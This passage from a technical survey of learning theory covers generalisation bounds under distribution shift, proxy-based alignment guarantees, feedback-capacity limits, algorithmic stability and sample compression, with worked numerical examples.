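Dependence on dimension is most severe when we learn a distribution from samples. Distributionally robust optimisation, the field from which Herceg and Antunes take the Wasserstein ball, usually centres the ball on the training sample and makes it large enough to contain the true source distribution. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, explain that the radius then typically has to be of order $n^{-1/d}$. Balls of radius $a$ around $n$ points fill a volume of order $na^d$ at most, so when inputs are spread over a cube, most new points lie at a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$ from the nearest training point. Moving the sample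 onto the true distribution therefore requires moving probability mass an average distance of at least that order. Halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, or about four million times as much for disturbances of 22 numbers.

Herceg and Antunes avoid this rate by centring the ball on the true source $D_s$. They need to estimate only the average loss under $D_s$, not $D_s$ itself, and the PAC-Bayes theorem does that without reference to $d$. But $\rho$ remains an assumption. Measuring it by comparing a source sample with a target sample would bring back the rate $n^{-1/d}$, because even two samples from the same distribution are about that far apart.

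A KL ball centred on the raw sample fails for a continuous source, because the sample puts all its probability on $n$ points that have probability zero under the source. The sample first has to be smoothed, which again introduces a dependence on $d$. Iyengar and colleagues instead propose centring the ball on a fitted parametric model. For a Gaussian with known covariance, this replaces the $n^{-1/d}$ rate with a Wasserstein error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, plus a constant misspecification error that reflects how far the true distribution is from any such Gaussian and does not shrink with more data.

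The shift can also grow with $d$, even if we know both distributions exactly. Suppose we have $d$ independent yes-or-no measurements, each "yes" half the time in the source and 55% of the time in the target. One measurement has a largest density ratio of 1.1 and a divergence of 0.005 nats. Ratios multiply and divergences add, so for 100 measurements the largest ratio is about 13,800 and the divergence is 0.5 nats. At about 780 measurements, a KL budget that covers this shift allows a predictor with 2% source risk to be wrong every time, though each measurement has changed only slightly. The voters' disagreement avoids this problem because it depends only on how the voters respond to the inputs. But the disagreement bound achieves this by leaving the rest of the shift in a term we can't measure.

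### Guarantees over many environments

Another approach treats a change of distribution as ordinary sampling variation. Someone who trains a model on pictures from many rivers and then uses it on a new river can treat each river as one example from a distribution over rivers. Majumdar and colleagues derive their basic guarantee this way, with no allowance for shift. The environments $E_1, \dots, E_n$ are independent draws, the loss is the cost of running the controller in one of them, and the PAC-Bayes theorem applies unchanged with $n$ as the number of environments.

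For the simulated vehicle, they chose among 50 steering rules with a uniform prior. At 99% confidence, the guaranteed collision rate was at most 17.8% with 100 training environments and 9.6% with 10,000. The true rates were 8.7% and 8.3%. For a neural network that chooses how a robot arm should grasp an object, training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% on new ones. They also trained a controller for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments. Its guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. The theorem covers new simulated environments, so the real flights also test whether the simulation was realistic, but 20 flights provide only limited evidence.

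The guarantee is an average over environments. A controller with a collision rate of 10% could collide in a tenth of all flights in every building, or in every flight in a tenth of the buildings. More data from the same environment doesn't help, because $n$ counts environments. A million labelled pictures from one river give $n = 1$ and a vacuous bound. If the next environment comes from a different distribution over environments, the bound again needs a shift term, this time for the shift between those distributions, which is why Majumdar and colleagues added the KL budget.

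### Imperfect objectives as a sample

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, apply the same idea to the gap between what people want from an AI system and the objective they train it on. They call their framework *Aligned-PAC*. A single objective always leaves something out. For example, a self-driving system trained to imitate human drivers can improve its average score on wide, empty roads while becoming worse at rare hazards. They propose describing the intention through many specific requirements, which they call proxies. Each proxy consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold $\tau$ for the acceptable loss. The proxies come from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$, and the aim is to minimise the probability that the system violates a newly drawn one:

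$$P_{(\ell, D, \tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\big).$$

Once the system meets a threshold, doing better on that proxy earns nothing, so good lane-keeping can't make up for hitting pedestrians.

The firmest results concern a system that is already trained. It can be certified to violate at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requirements by more than $\gamma$ if it passes tests on $2\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ newly drawn proxies, each using $\ln 2/(2\gamma^2)$ examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes 120 proxies and 35 examples for each. A system that violates more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1 passes all 120 tests with probability at most 5%. The model's complexity does not matter because the model was fixed before the test, as with a held-out test set.

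They also study how to estimate the difference between performance on training proxies and on all proxies, measured by the average squared violation. The obvious estimator is biased. If a proxy's true loss is exactly at a threshold of ½, noise in $k$ yes-or-no test results creates an apparent squared violation of $1/(8k)$ on average, and averaging over more proxies does not remove it. They correct this bias by testing most proxies on very few examples and a small number of proxies on many, then using the heavily tested proxies to estimate the correction. This requires on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ proxies and the same order of examples in total, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

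The proposed training method repeatedly fits a model to a weighted mixture of proxies, then raises the weights of the proxies that model handles badly. The final system picks one of the fitted models at random for each task. The theorem assumes that some single model meets almost every requirement by a margin, and that each round of training comes close enough to the best weighted loss. If each round beats the weighted thresholds by 0.1, then for 100 proxies and 95% confidence the theorem's sufficient condition is about 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. Larger test batches reduce this number, but the theorem still requires more than 900 rounds. To be practical, training would have to converge in far fewer rounds than that.

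The theorem covers only the proxies used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many proxies a learner must train on before it also succeeds on new ones. In principle, the PAC-Bayes theorem gives an answer if we can calculate each expected loss exactly and count each proxy as one example, with loss 1 when the system violates it. But with 1,000 proxies, the square-root bound is vacuous unless the posterior is within about 2,000 nats of the prior, which is a severe limit for a large model trained from a generic prior. Every result is also relative to $\mathcal{T}$. If the people or AI systems that write the requirements all overlook something, new requirements from the same source will omit it too. The difference between $\mathcal{T}$ and what people actually want is a shift term that the framework does not measure.

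### When feedback is the bottleneck

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models the feedback that people give to language models during training. A person wants some target $U$, forms a judgement about it, and expresses that judgement as feedback $Y$. Both steps lose information, so $Y$ carries at most $C$ nats about $U$ on average, given the context. Cao derives a lower and an upper bound on risk, both of which depend on the capacity $C$.

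For the lower bound, suppose that $U$ is equally likely to be any of $M$ targets, and that an action suited to the wrong target has a loss of at least $\varepsilon + \Delta$. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits how often anyone can identify the target from $C$ nats of information, and it follows that

$$\text{risk} \ge (\varepsilon + \Delta)\Big(1 - \frac{C + \ln 2}{\ln M}\Big).$$

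With 1,000 targets, a loss of 1 for every wrong choice and a capacity of 2 nats, the risk is at least 61%. This bound does not depend on the number of training examples, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome it.

That conclusion depends on what $Y$ stands for. If $Y$ is a single judgement and the target stays the same, as a person's values presumably do, then $k$ independent judgements can carry up to $kC$ nats. In the example, the lower bound falls to 3% after three judgements and to zero after four. Additional labels are useless only if each concerns a new target or if the total information in all the feedback has a fixed limit. The bound also assumes that the targets are equally likely in every context. This assumption fails for a model that has already learned from human writing what people usually want.

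The upper bound is the PAC-Bayes square-root bound. Cao limits its expected KL divergence by $nC$ plus further terms, since $n$ pieces of feedback can carry at most $nC$ nats about their targets. When we substitute this limit into $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/(2n)}$, the $n$ cancels and leaves at least $\sqrt{C/2}$. For a capacity of $C = 2$ nats this is 1, which is vacuous. The actual divergence may be much smaller, but then the capacity is not what makes the bound useful. The upper bound applies to the loss that the trainer can observe. It bounds the true risk only if the observable loss has a special matching form and the data come from the same mixture of targets as in the lower bound.

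Capacity also measures how much information the feedback carries even when the feedback is wrong. A rater who always marks the worse of two answers as better transmits as much information as an accurate rater. With enough capacity, Cao's lower bound is zero for both raters, but a model trained to match the first rater's labels would learn to prefer the worse answer every time.

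## Bounds from algorithmic stability

Stability bounds depend on how much any single training example can change the predictor's losses, whereas PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds depend on how strongly the training data as a whole influences the predictor. For some algorithms, a single example can change the losses only slightly, however many weights the predictor has, which gives a dimension-free bound on the source risk.

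Write $A(S)$ for the predictor that an algorithm $A$ returns from a sample $S$ of $n$ examples, and $S^i$ for the same sample with $z_i'$ in place of its $i$-th example $z_i$. The *uniform stability* of the algorithm is

$$\beta = \sup_{S,\,i,\,z_i',\,z}\big|\ell(A(S),z) - \ell(A(S^i),z)\big|,$$

the largest change in the loss $\ell$ at any point $z$ when we replace one training example. An algorithm that ignores its data has $\beta = 0$. The idea comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, who removed an example instead of replacing it. We can replace an example by removing one and adding another, so $\beta$ is at most twice their value.

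### Why stable algorithms generalise

Let $z_i'$ be a fresh draw from the source distribution. The algorithm has not seen it when it trains on $S$, so the expected risk of $A(S)$ is the average of $\ell(A(S), z_i')$. The expected loss on the $i$-th training example is the average of $\ell(A(S), z_i)$. Since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ have the same distribution, we can swap their names, which turns this second average into that of $\ell(A(S^i), z_i')$. Therefore

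$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S)) - \hat R(A(S))\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),z_i') - \ell(A(S^i),z_i')\big] \le \beta.$$

Each term compares two predictors at the same point, and their training samples differ in one example.

This bounds the average gap over samples. For a bound that holds with high probability, Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent variables strays from its mean if no single variable affects it much. Suppose losses lie between 0 and $M$. Replacing one example changes the risk by at most $\beta$ and the empirical risk by at most $\beta + M/n$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

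$$R(A(S)) \le \hat R(A(S)) + \beta + (2n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$, $M = 1$ and 95% confidence, the error term is 0.037 if $\beta = 1/n$. It rises to 2.47 if $\beta = 1/\sqrt n = 0.01$, although the average gap is then at most 0.01. More data does not help at this rate, because $\sqrt n\,\beta$ stays at 1.

Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, made the first improvement, to order $\sqrt{(\beta + 1/n)\ln(1/\delta)}$ for losses of at most 1. With $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$, this shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, then found where the original proof was wasteful. It allows for the possibility that the contributions of all $n$ examples to the gap stray in the same direction at once, but in a stable algorithm any two contributions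 are almost uncorrelated. Their bound is, up to a constant factor,

$$|R(A(S)) - \hat R(A(S))| \lesssim \beta\ln n\,\ln\frac1\delta + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

They asked whether the factor $\ln n$ was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed it. They bound the moments of the gap with explicit constants, and applying Markov's inequality to the moment of order $\ln(1/\delta)$ gives, for $\delta \le e^{-2}$,

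$$|R(A(S)) - \hat R(A(S))| \le e\Big[33\,\beta\ln\frac1\delta + M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big].$$

The table compares the two explicit bounds for $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$, $M = 1$ and 95% confidence.

| $n$ | Limit on the average gap | McDiarmid bound | Bound without $\ln n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 2.45 | 0.28 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 2.45 | 0.03 |

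The new bound has the right rate, but its constants are large, and it remains vacuous until about 76,000 examples.

Better proofs could reduce the constants but not the rate. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed, for every large enough $n$ and every $\beta$ up to $M$, a learner whose gap reaches the order of this bound at all confidence levels down to $\delta = e^{-cn}$, for some constant $c$. The learner uses a huge number of random binary features and responds to one only if it is unusually common in the training sample. Replacing a training example changes each response by at most $\beta$, but with so many features, one of them is occasionally that common by chance, which produces a large gap. The number of features is typically exponential in $n$, which is allowed because uniform stability puts no limit on dimension. A tighter bound for a particular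 algorithm therefore has to use more than $\beta$ and $M$.

### Regularised convex learning

The standard stable algorithm adds a penalty on long weight vectors. Suppose the loss is convex in the weights $w$ and $L$-Lipschitz, and restrict the weights to length at most $B$. The algorithm returns the weights $w_S$ that minimise

$$F_S(w) = \hat R_S(w) + \frac\lambda2\|w\|^2.$$

The penalty makes $F_S$ curve upwards in every direction, so any other $w$ satisfies $F_S(w) \ge F_S(w_S) + \frac\lambda2\|w - w_S\|^2$. Let $w'$ be the minimiser after we replace one example, and let $\Delta$ be the distance between $w'$ and $w_S$. Apply the inequality once to each sample and add the results. All the terms cancel except those for the replaced example and its replacement:

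$$\lambda\Delta^2 \le \frac1n\big[\ell(w',z_i) - \ell(w_S,z_i) + \ell(w_S,z_i') - \ell(w',z_i')\big] \le \frac{2L\Delta}{n}.$$

Hence $\Delta \le 2L/(\lambda n)$. The loss changes by at most $L$ times this distance, so

$$\beta \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

The number of weights $d$ never entered the calculation.

A larger $\lambda$ makes the algorithm more stable but pulls the weights further from those that fit best. Let $w^*$ have the lowest risk among weights of length at most $B$. Since $w_S$ minimises $F_S$, its training loss is at most $F_S(w^*)$, which averages $R(w^*) + \frac\lambda2\|w^*\|^2$. Adding the average gap gives

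$$\mathbb{E}[R(w_S)] \le R(w^*) + \frac{\lambda B^2}{2} + \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

The two error terms are equal when $\lambda = 2L/(B\sqrt n)$, and their sum is then $2LB/\sqrt n$.

With $LB = 1$, the stability bound needs 1,600 examples to guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.05, however many weights the model has. The Gaussian PAC-Bayes calculation for a million weights needed about 2 billion examples to bring its complexity term down to 0.05. However, the PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for any training method and also covers non-convex losses, while the stability bound holds only on average over samples, for this algorithm and a convex loss.

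High confidence need not require many more examples. The excess risk cannot be negative, so by Markov's inequality it is at most twice its mean with probability at least one half. Suppose we train five predictors on separate batches of 6,400 examples each. Each predictor has a mean excess risk of at most 0.025, so with probability at least $31/32$ at least one of them has an excess risk of at most 0.05. We can then use a held-out set to choose a good one, which adds only a small error because there are five candidates. With the bound from the table, getting the gap below 0.05 would take about 30 million examples.

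The product $LB$ replaces the dimension. If good predictions require weight vectors whose length grows as $\sqrt d$, the excess risk is again of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

Classification also needs a substitute for the 0–1 loss. That loss can only change by 0 or 1, so its $\beta$ is 0 or 1, and Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that $\beta = 0$ means the algorithm always returns the same predictor. A common substitute is the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y\langle w,x\rangle)$, which is convex and never smaller than the 0–1 loss. If inputs have length at most 1, then $L = 1$. If the whole distribution has margin at least 0.1, some weight vector of length 10 has zero hinge loss, so with 100,000 examples the expected error is at most $2 \times 10/\sqrt{100{,}000} = 6.3\%$. The PAC-Bayes margin bound gave 1.2% for the noisy predictor with the same margin and sample size, because its small-kl form tightens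 much more when the training error is zero.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Most large models are trained by stochastic gradient descent rather than by explicit minimisation of this kind. Each step picks a training example at random and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on it. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proved that this procedure is stable if training is short enough.

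Suppose the loss is convex, $L$-Lipschitz and *$s$-smooth*, which means that its gradient changes by at most $s$ per unit of distance. Run the algorithm on $S$ and on $S^i$ with the same random choices. When both runs use a shared example, the step cannot increase the distance between their weights, provided that the step size $\alpha_t$ is at most $2/s$. In one dimension, for example, convexity means that the two points never move apart, and the limit on the step size stops them from overshooting each other by more than their original distance. With probability $1/n$ the runs use the example that differs, and their distance grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$. After $T$ steps,

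$$\beta \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T \alpha_t,$$

where $\beta$ now refers to the average over the algorithm's random choices. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the theorem in this form.

With $L = B = 1$, 10,000 examples and a constant step size of 0.01, the condition requires $s \le 200$. Then $\beta$ is at most 0.02 after 10,000 steps, 0.2 after 100,000 and 1 after 500,000. We don't need stability for a single pass through the data, because each example is new when the algorithm uses it. A classical argument then limits the excess risk of the averaged weights to $LB/\sqrt n = 0.01$. Stability is useful for later passes, when the algorithm reuses examples.

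The bound becomes much worse if the loss has kinks, which adversarial training can introduce by fitting worst-case versions of the inputs. Two nearby points can then have very different gradients, so a step on a shared example can push them apart. Convexity still limits the increase in their squared distance to $4\alpha^2L^2$ per step, which adds a term of order $L^2\alpha\sqrt T$ to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $T = 10{,}000$, $\alpha\sqrt T$ is already 1.

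If the loss is not convex, a step can multiply the distance by $1 + \alpha_ts$. With $\alpha_t = 0.01$ and $s = 10$, a thousand steps could magnify an initial difference by a factor of $10^{41}$. Hardt and colleagues also have bounds for non-convex losses, where they limit this growth by letting the steps shrink. With $\alpha_t = 1/(st)$, the factor after a thousand steps is only about 1,000. But for $s = 10$, the first million of these steps add up to 1.44, so the weights move at most $1.44L$ from where they started. A bound that requires such small steps is of little use for networks that people train with larger steps.

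### Where uniform convergence fails

For classification, the VC dimension determines how many examples uniform convergence needs, and in the worst case every learner needs nearly as many. This does not hold for general convex losses, the setting of *stochastic convex optimisation*. Here the learner sees $n$ random convex losses and tries to minimise their expected value. In the usual version the losses are 1-Lipschitz and the weights have length at most 1, so $LB = 1$ and regularised learning has an excess risk of at most $2/\sqrt n$.

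Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that minimising the training loss without a penalty can fail whenever $n \le d/6$. His construction starts with a list of $2^{d/6}$ unit vectors, no two of which have an inner product above ½. An example is a random subset $V$ of the list, which contains each vector with probability ½. The loss of $w$ on this example is

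$$\max\Big\{\tfrac12,\ \max_{v\in V}\langle v, w\rangle\Big\}.$$

At a listed vector $v$, the loss is 1 if $V$ contains $v$ and ½ otherwise, so the risk of $v$ is ¾. The zero vector always has a loss of ½, the lowest possible value. With $d = 6{,}000$ and 1,000 examples, the chance that a given listed vector is missing from every example is $2^{-1000}$, but the list has $2^{1000}$ vectors, so with probability 63% at least one is missing. That vector has the minimum training loss of ½, so an algorithm that only minimises the training loss may return it, even though its risk is ¾. The zero vector minimises both the training loss and the penalty, so regularised learning returns it.

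Feldman proved that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed is at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ for uniform convergence and $d/\varepsilon$ for minimising the training loss. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that $d/\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for any minimiser, up to logarithmic factors. For $d$ equal to a million and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, leaving out constants and logarithms, uniform convergence needs 400 million examples and minimising the training loss needs 20 million. Regularised learning needs 1,600. Feldman also showed that a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values does not remove the dependence on $d$. Such a penalty lacks the upward curvature that the stability proof uses.

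The failure can occur even when the training loss has only one minimiser. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a problem in $6n$ dimensions where, with probability at least ½, the minimiser is unique and its excess risk does not shrink as $n$ grows. Nor does the excess risk shrink for any other weight vector whose training loss is within order $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum, which is about $10^{-6}$ for 10,000 examples. In this worst case, a learner must therefore accept a larger training loss to generalise. Regularised learning does so, with a training loss up to order $1/\sqrt n$ above the minimum, or about 0.01 for the same number of examples.

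### When gradient descent depends on dimension

Full-batch gradient descent uses the average gradient over all $n$ examples at every step. One might expect it to do at least as well as the stochastic version, but in the worst case it does not. With step size $\eta$ and $T$ steps, its excess risk on losses with kinks is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta T}{n} + \eta\sqrt T.$$

The first term is the remaining training error, and the other two come from stability. Raef Bassily and colleagues proved this bound, which is dimension-free. To get an excess of order $1/\sqrt n$, we can take $T = n^2$ and $\eta = n^{-3/2}$. With 10,000 examples, that means 100 million steps, each requiring 10,000 gradients.

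The usual choice is $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt T$ and far fewer steps, for which the last term is useless. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) shows that this reflects a real limitation of gradient descent rather than a weakness of the proof. For $T$ up to order $n^{3/2}$, there are problems on which the excess risk is at least of order $d/n + 1/\sqrt n$, with this lower bound capped at a constant that does not depend on $n$. The losses in these problems lead gradient descent step by step towards a bad minimiser like Feldman's. On the same problems, one pass of stochastic gradient descent with the same step size and $T = n$ has an excess risk of at most order $1/\sqrt n$. Livni's lower bound never exceeds about 0.000007, however, so it establishes how the error grows with dimension but not that the error is large in practice.

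Training for too long causes a similar failure. Burla and Livni prove that the excess risk of gradient descent can be constant once $\eta T$ reaches order $n^{3/2}$, because the algorithm then gets too close to the minimum of the training loss. In the stable setting above, $\eta T$ is only $\sqrt n$. It is unknown whether the excess risk can be constant when $\eta T$ is between $n$ and $n^{3/2}$. At $\eta T = n$, the lower bound is of order $n^{-1/4}$, while the upper bound does not shrink with $n$. If the losses are smooth, the term $\eta\sqrt T$ disappears from the stability bound, but minimising the training loss can still fail, as a smooth version of Feldman's construction shows.

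### Information about the data that does no harm

Stable algorithms succeed on all these problems, but mutual information and CMI may not explain why, because a predictor can reveal which examples it was trained on while treating them almost the same as new ones.

Suppose each example is a vector $z$ with a million entries, each equal to $+0.001$ or $-0.001$ with equal probability, and the loss is $-\langle w,z\rangle$. With 10,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.02$, regularised learning returns $w = 50\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the average training example. The inner product $\langle w,z\rangle$ averages 0.005 on training examples and zero on new ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 in both cases, so someone who knows $w$ can tell them apart with almost no errors. In the CMI experiment, they could therefore recover nearly all 10,000 coin tosses from $w$. The CMI is then about 6,931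 nats and the bound on the expected gap is 1.18, the same as for an algorithm that outputs its training set. The actual expected gap is 0.005, and the stability bound is 0.01.

With 100 coordinates instead of a million, and entries scaled to keep the length of $z$ at 1, the standard deviation would be 0.05 and $w$ would reveal little about any one coin toss. The amount of information $w$ reveals therefore depends on the dimension, though the gap is the same in both cases.

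Three papers show that the problem is general. An earlier paper by Livni (2023) proves that learning in stochastic convex optimisation can require mutual information that grows with the dimension. Idan Attias and colleagues proved in 2024 that any learner with excess risk $\varepsilon$ must have a CMI of at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ on some problem. A learner with the best possible rate has $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, so its CMI is of order $n$ and the bound $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues showed in 2023 that several mutual-information, CMI and PAC-Bayes bounds fail to give the best rate for gradient descent, even when Gaussian noise is added to its final weights.

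One reply is to measure the information in a simplified version of the predictor. Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, describe a bound from their earlier work with colleagues, for losses with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$R - \hat R \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(r + \ln(1/\delta))}{n}} + \varepsilon.$$

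Here $r$ is the number of nats needed to describe the simplified predictor, and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed difference between its generalisation gap and the original predictor's. Their 2023 paper lets $r$ vary with the sample, so the bound includes several PAC-Bayes bounds as special cases.

A random projection does this for the million-coordinate example. We draw a vector $g$ of a million standard Gaussian numbers without looking at the data, keep only the number $a = \langle g,w\rangle$, and replace $\langle w,z\rangle$ with $a\langle g,z\rangle$. The two are equal on average over $g$, so the expected gap is the same. If we round $a$ to one of 100 levels between $-2$ and 2, the rounded value carries at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats about the data, and the mutual-information bound is about 0.06 in any dimension. In 2025 Sefidgaran, Kimia Nadjahi and Zaidi combined projection with lossy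 compression to get bounds of order $1/\sqrt n$ on problems where the earlier information bounds fail. The example works because the loss is linear in the weights. For other losses we first have to show that simplifying the predictor preserves the gap, which can be as hard as bounding the gap directly.

### A prior centred on the expected output

Stability can also supply a PAC-Bayes prior. A prior may depend on the data distribution but not on the sample, so Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, centred it on the average weight vector that the algorithm would return over all possible samples. The posterior is a Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ around the weights $w_S$ that it actually returned, and the divergence is

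$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w_S - \mathbb{E}[w_S]\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Nobody knows $\mathbb{E}[w_S]$, but we only need the distance to it. If replacing one example moves the weights by at most $c$, then a version of McDiarmid's inequality for vectors shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this distance is at most $c\sqrt n\,\big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(1/\delta)}\big)$. Putting this into a small-kl bound gives, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

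$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q),R(Q)\big) \le \frac1n\Big[\frac{nc^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\delta}\Big)^2 + \ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}\Big]$$

whenever the risk exceeds the empirical risk. No dimension appears, and the theorem even covers weight vectors with infinitely many entries. It also applies directly to the 0–1 loss, because it requires the weights to be stable and not the loss.

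For regularised learning, $c$ is at most $2L/(\lambda n)$. With $L = 1$, 10,000 examples, $\delta = 0.025$ and $\lambda = 1$, the stability-based prior limits the divergence to $0.0011/\sigma^2$. A prior centred at zero gives $0.5/\sigma^2$ for weights of length 1. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the value that gave the best risk guarantee for $B = 1$, the stability-based limit rises to $2.8/\sigma^2$, so the prior centred at zero is better. The stability-based prior therefore helps most when the penalty is strong.

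The experiments show the same pattern. Rivasplata and colleagues trained support vector machines, which minimise the hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights, on five public datasets. They reported results for the smallest (768 examples, 8 features) and the largest (7,200 examples, 20 features), trying 49 combinations of penalty and kernel width (a setting that controls how quickly predictions vary with the input) on each. Two older stability bounds, including Bousquet and Elisseeff's, were vacuous for almost all combinations. The new bound was informative for strong penalties and loose for weak ones. On the smaller dataset, it was tighter than the bound with a prior centred at zero for nearly all the stronger penalties. On the larger dataset its advantage was limited, but choosing the settings that minimised it gave a test error of about 12%, much lower than choosing them with the zero-centred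 prior's bound. Rivasplata and colleagues believed that theirs was the first stability-based bound to give non-trivial values. They suggested applying it to neural networks, but this requires a limit on how far one example can move a network's weights.

### Interpolation and deep networks

Uniform stability fails completely for the many deep networks that can fit any labels. Suppose an algorithm fits every training sample perfectly, and one such sample contains a photograph labelled "cat". If we change only that label to "dog", the new predictor must label the photograph "dog". The 0–1 loss on the original example goes from 0 to 1, so $\beta = 1$ for any sample size. The supremum in the definition includes this mislabelled sample even if it would never occur in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* remarks that the worst-case definition can be too strong for large non-convex models,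 and that much recent theory uses weaker versions.

*Hypothesis stability* averages the change in loss over samples and new examples. For the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, removing a random training example changes the answer on a new input with probability at most $1/n$. Bousquet and Elisseeff combine this kind of stability with the *leave-one-out error* $\hat R_{\mathrm{loo}}$, found by removing each example in turn, retraining and testing on the removed example. If the hypothesis stability is $\beta_1$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

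$$R \le \hat R_{\mathrm{loo}} + \sqrt{\frac{M^2 + 6Mn\beta_1}{2n\delta}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.084 for the nearest-neighbour rule. If its leave-one-out error is 10%, its risk is at most 18.4%, although it fits all its training examples and has infinite VC dimension. The bound contains $1/\delta$ instead of $\ln(1/\delta)$, so the last term rises to 0.59 at 99.9% confidence. Computing the leave-one-out error for nearest neighbours only requires finding the closest other example to each training example, but for a neural network it would require training 10,000 networks. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy suggest that their sharper method could also work with the leave-one-out error, but note that proving stability for realistic interpolating algorithms would take more work.

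Recent papers on deep networks restrict either the training method or the solution. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) proves uniform-stability bounds for deep networks of finite width trained by a stochastic Gauss-Newton method, whose steps depend on curvature as well as gradients. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies networks that fit the training data with the shortest possible weight vector. If $\beta$ falls as a fixed negative power of $n$, the gap between risk and empirical risk goes to zero. But by the cat-and-dog argument, such a result must exclude samples that give the same input a different label, so it cannot explain good performance when labels are noisy.

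We also can't usually measure a network's uniform stability. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains that measuring it requires finding the worst case over all pairs of neighbouring training sets and all test points, which is usually intractable for deep networks. Retraining with a few examples replaced gives only a lower estimate of $\beta$, because some other replacement might change the losses more.

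Some interpolating algorithms have a simpler kind of stability. The linear predictor that separates the training data with the largest margin usually depends on only a few examples, and removing any of the others does not change it.

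## Bounds from sample compression

Sample compression applies to any predictor that we can rebuild from a few of its training examples, as we usually can with the largest-margin predictor. The other examples are not used in the rebuilding, so they can serve as a test set once we correct for how the trainer chose which examples to keep. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the idea in 1986. The resulting bounds depend on the number of examples kept, $k$, and not directly on the number of weights or coordinates, although $k$ may grow with either.

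### Four points and a rectangle

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) illustrates the method with axis-parallel rectangles. Suppose a picture from the underwater camera shows a sea bass exactly when its size and brightness both lie between certain limits, so that the bass pictures fill an unknown rectangle. From $n$ labelled pictures, keep the bass pictures with the smallest size, largest size, lowest brightness and highest brightness, and predict "bass" inside the smallest rectangle that contains these four. This rectangle contains every bass picture in the sample, because none lies beyond the extremes. It contains no other picture, because it lies inside the true rectangle. Four labelled points are therefore enough to recover all $n$ labels. If the sample has no bass, keep nothing and always predict "not bass".

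A sample compression scheme for a class consists of two rules that we fix before seeing the data. The first picks at most $k$ labelled examples from the sample and may add up to $b$ bits of side information. The second turns these into a predictor that labels the whole sample correctly. The same limits $k$ and $b$ must hold for every sample, of any size, that some member of the class labels correctly.

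To prove the risk bound, first suppose we choose which sample positions to keep before seeing the data, say the 3rd, 41st, 500th and 872nd of 1,000. The rebuilt predictor depends only on those four examples, so the other 996 are independent of it. If its risk exceeds $\varepsilon$, it labels all 996 correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{996} \le e^{-996\varepsilon}$.

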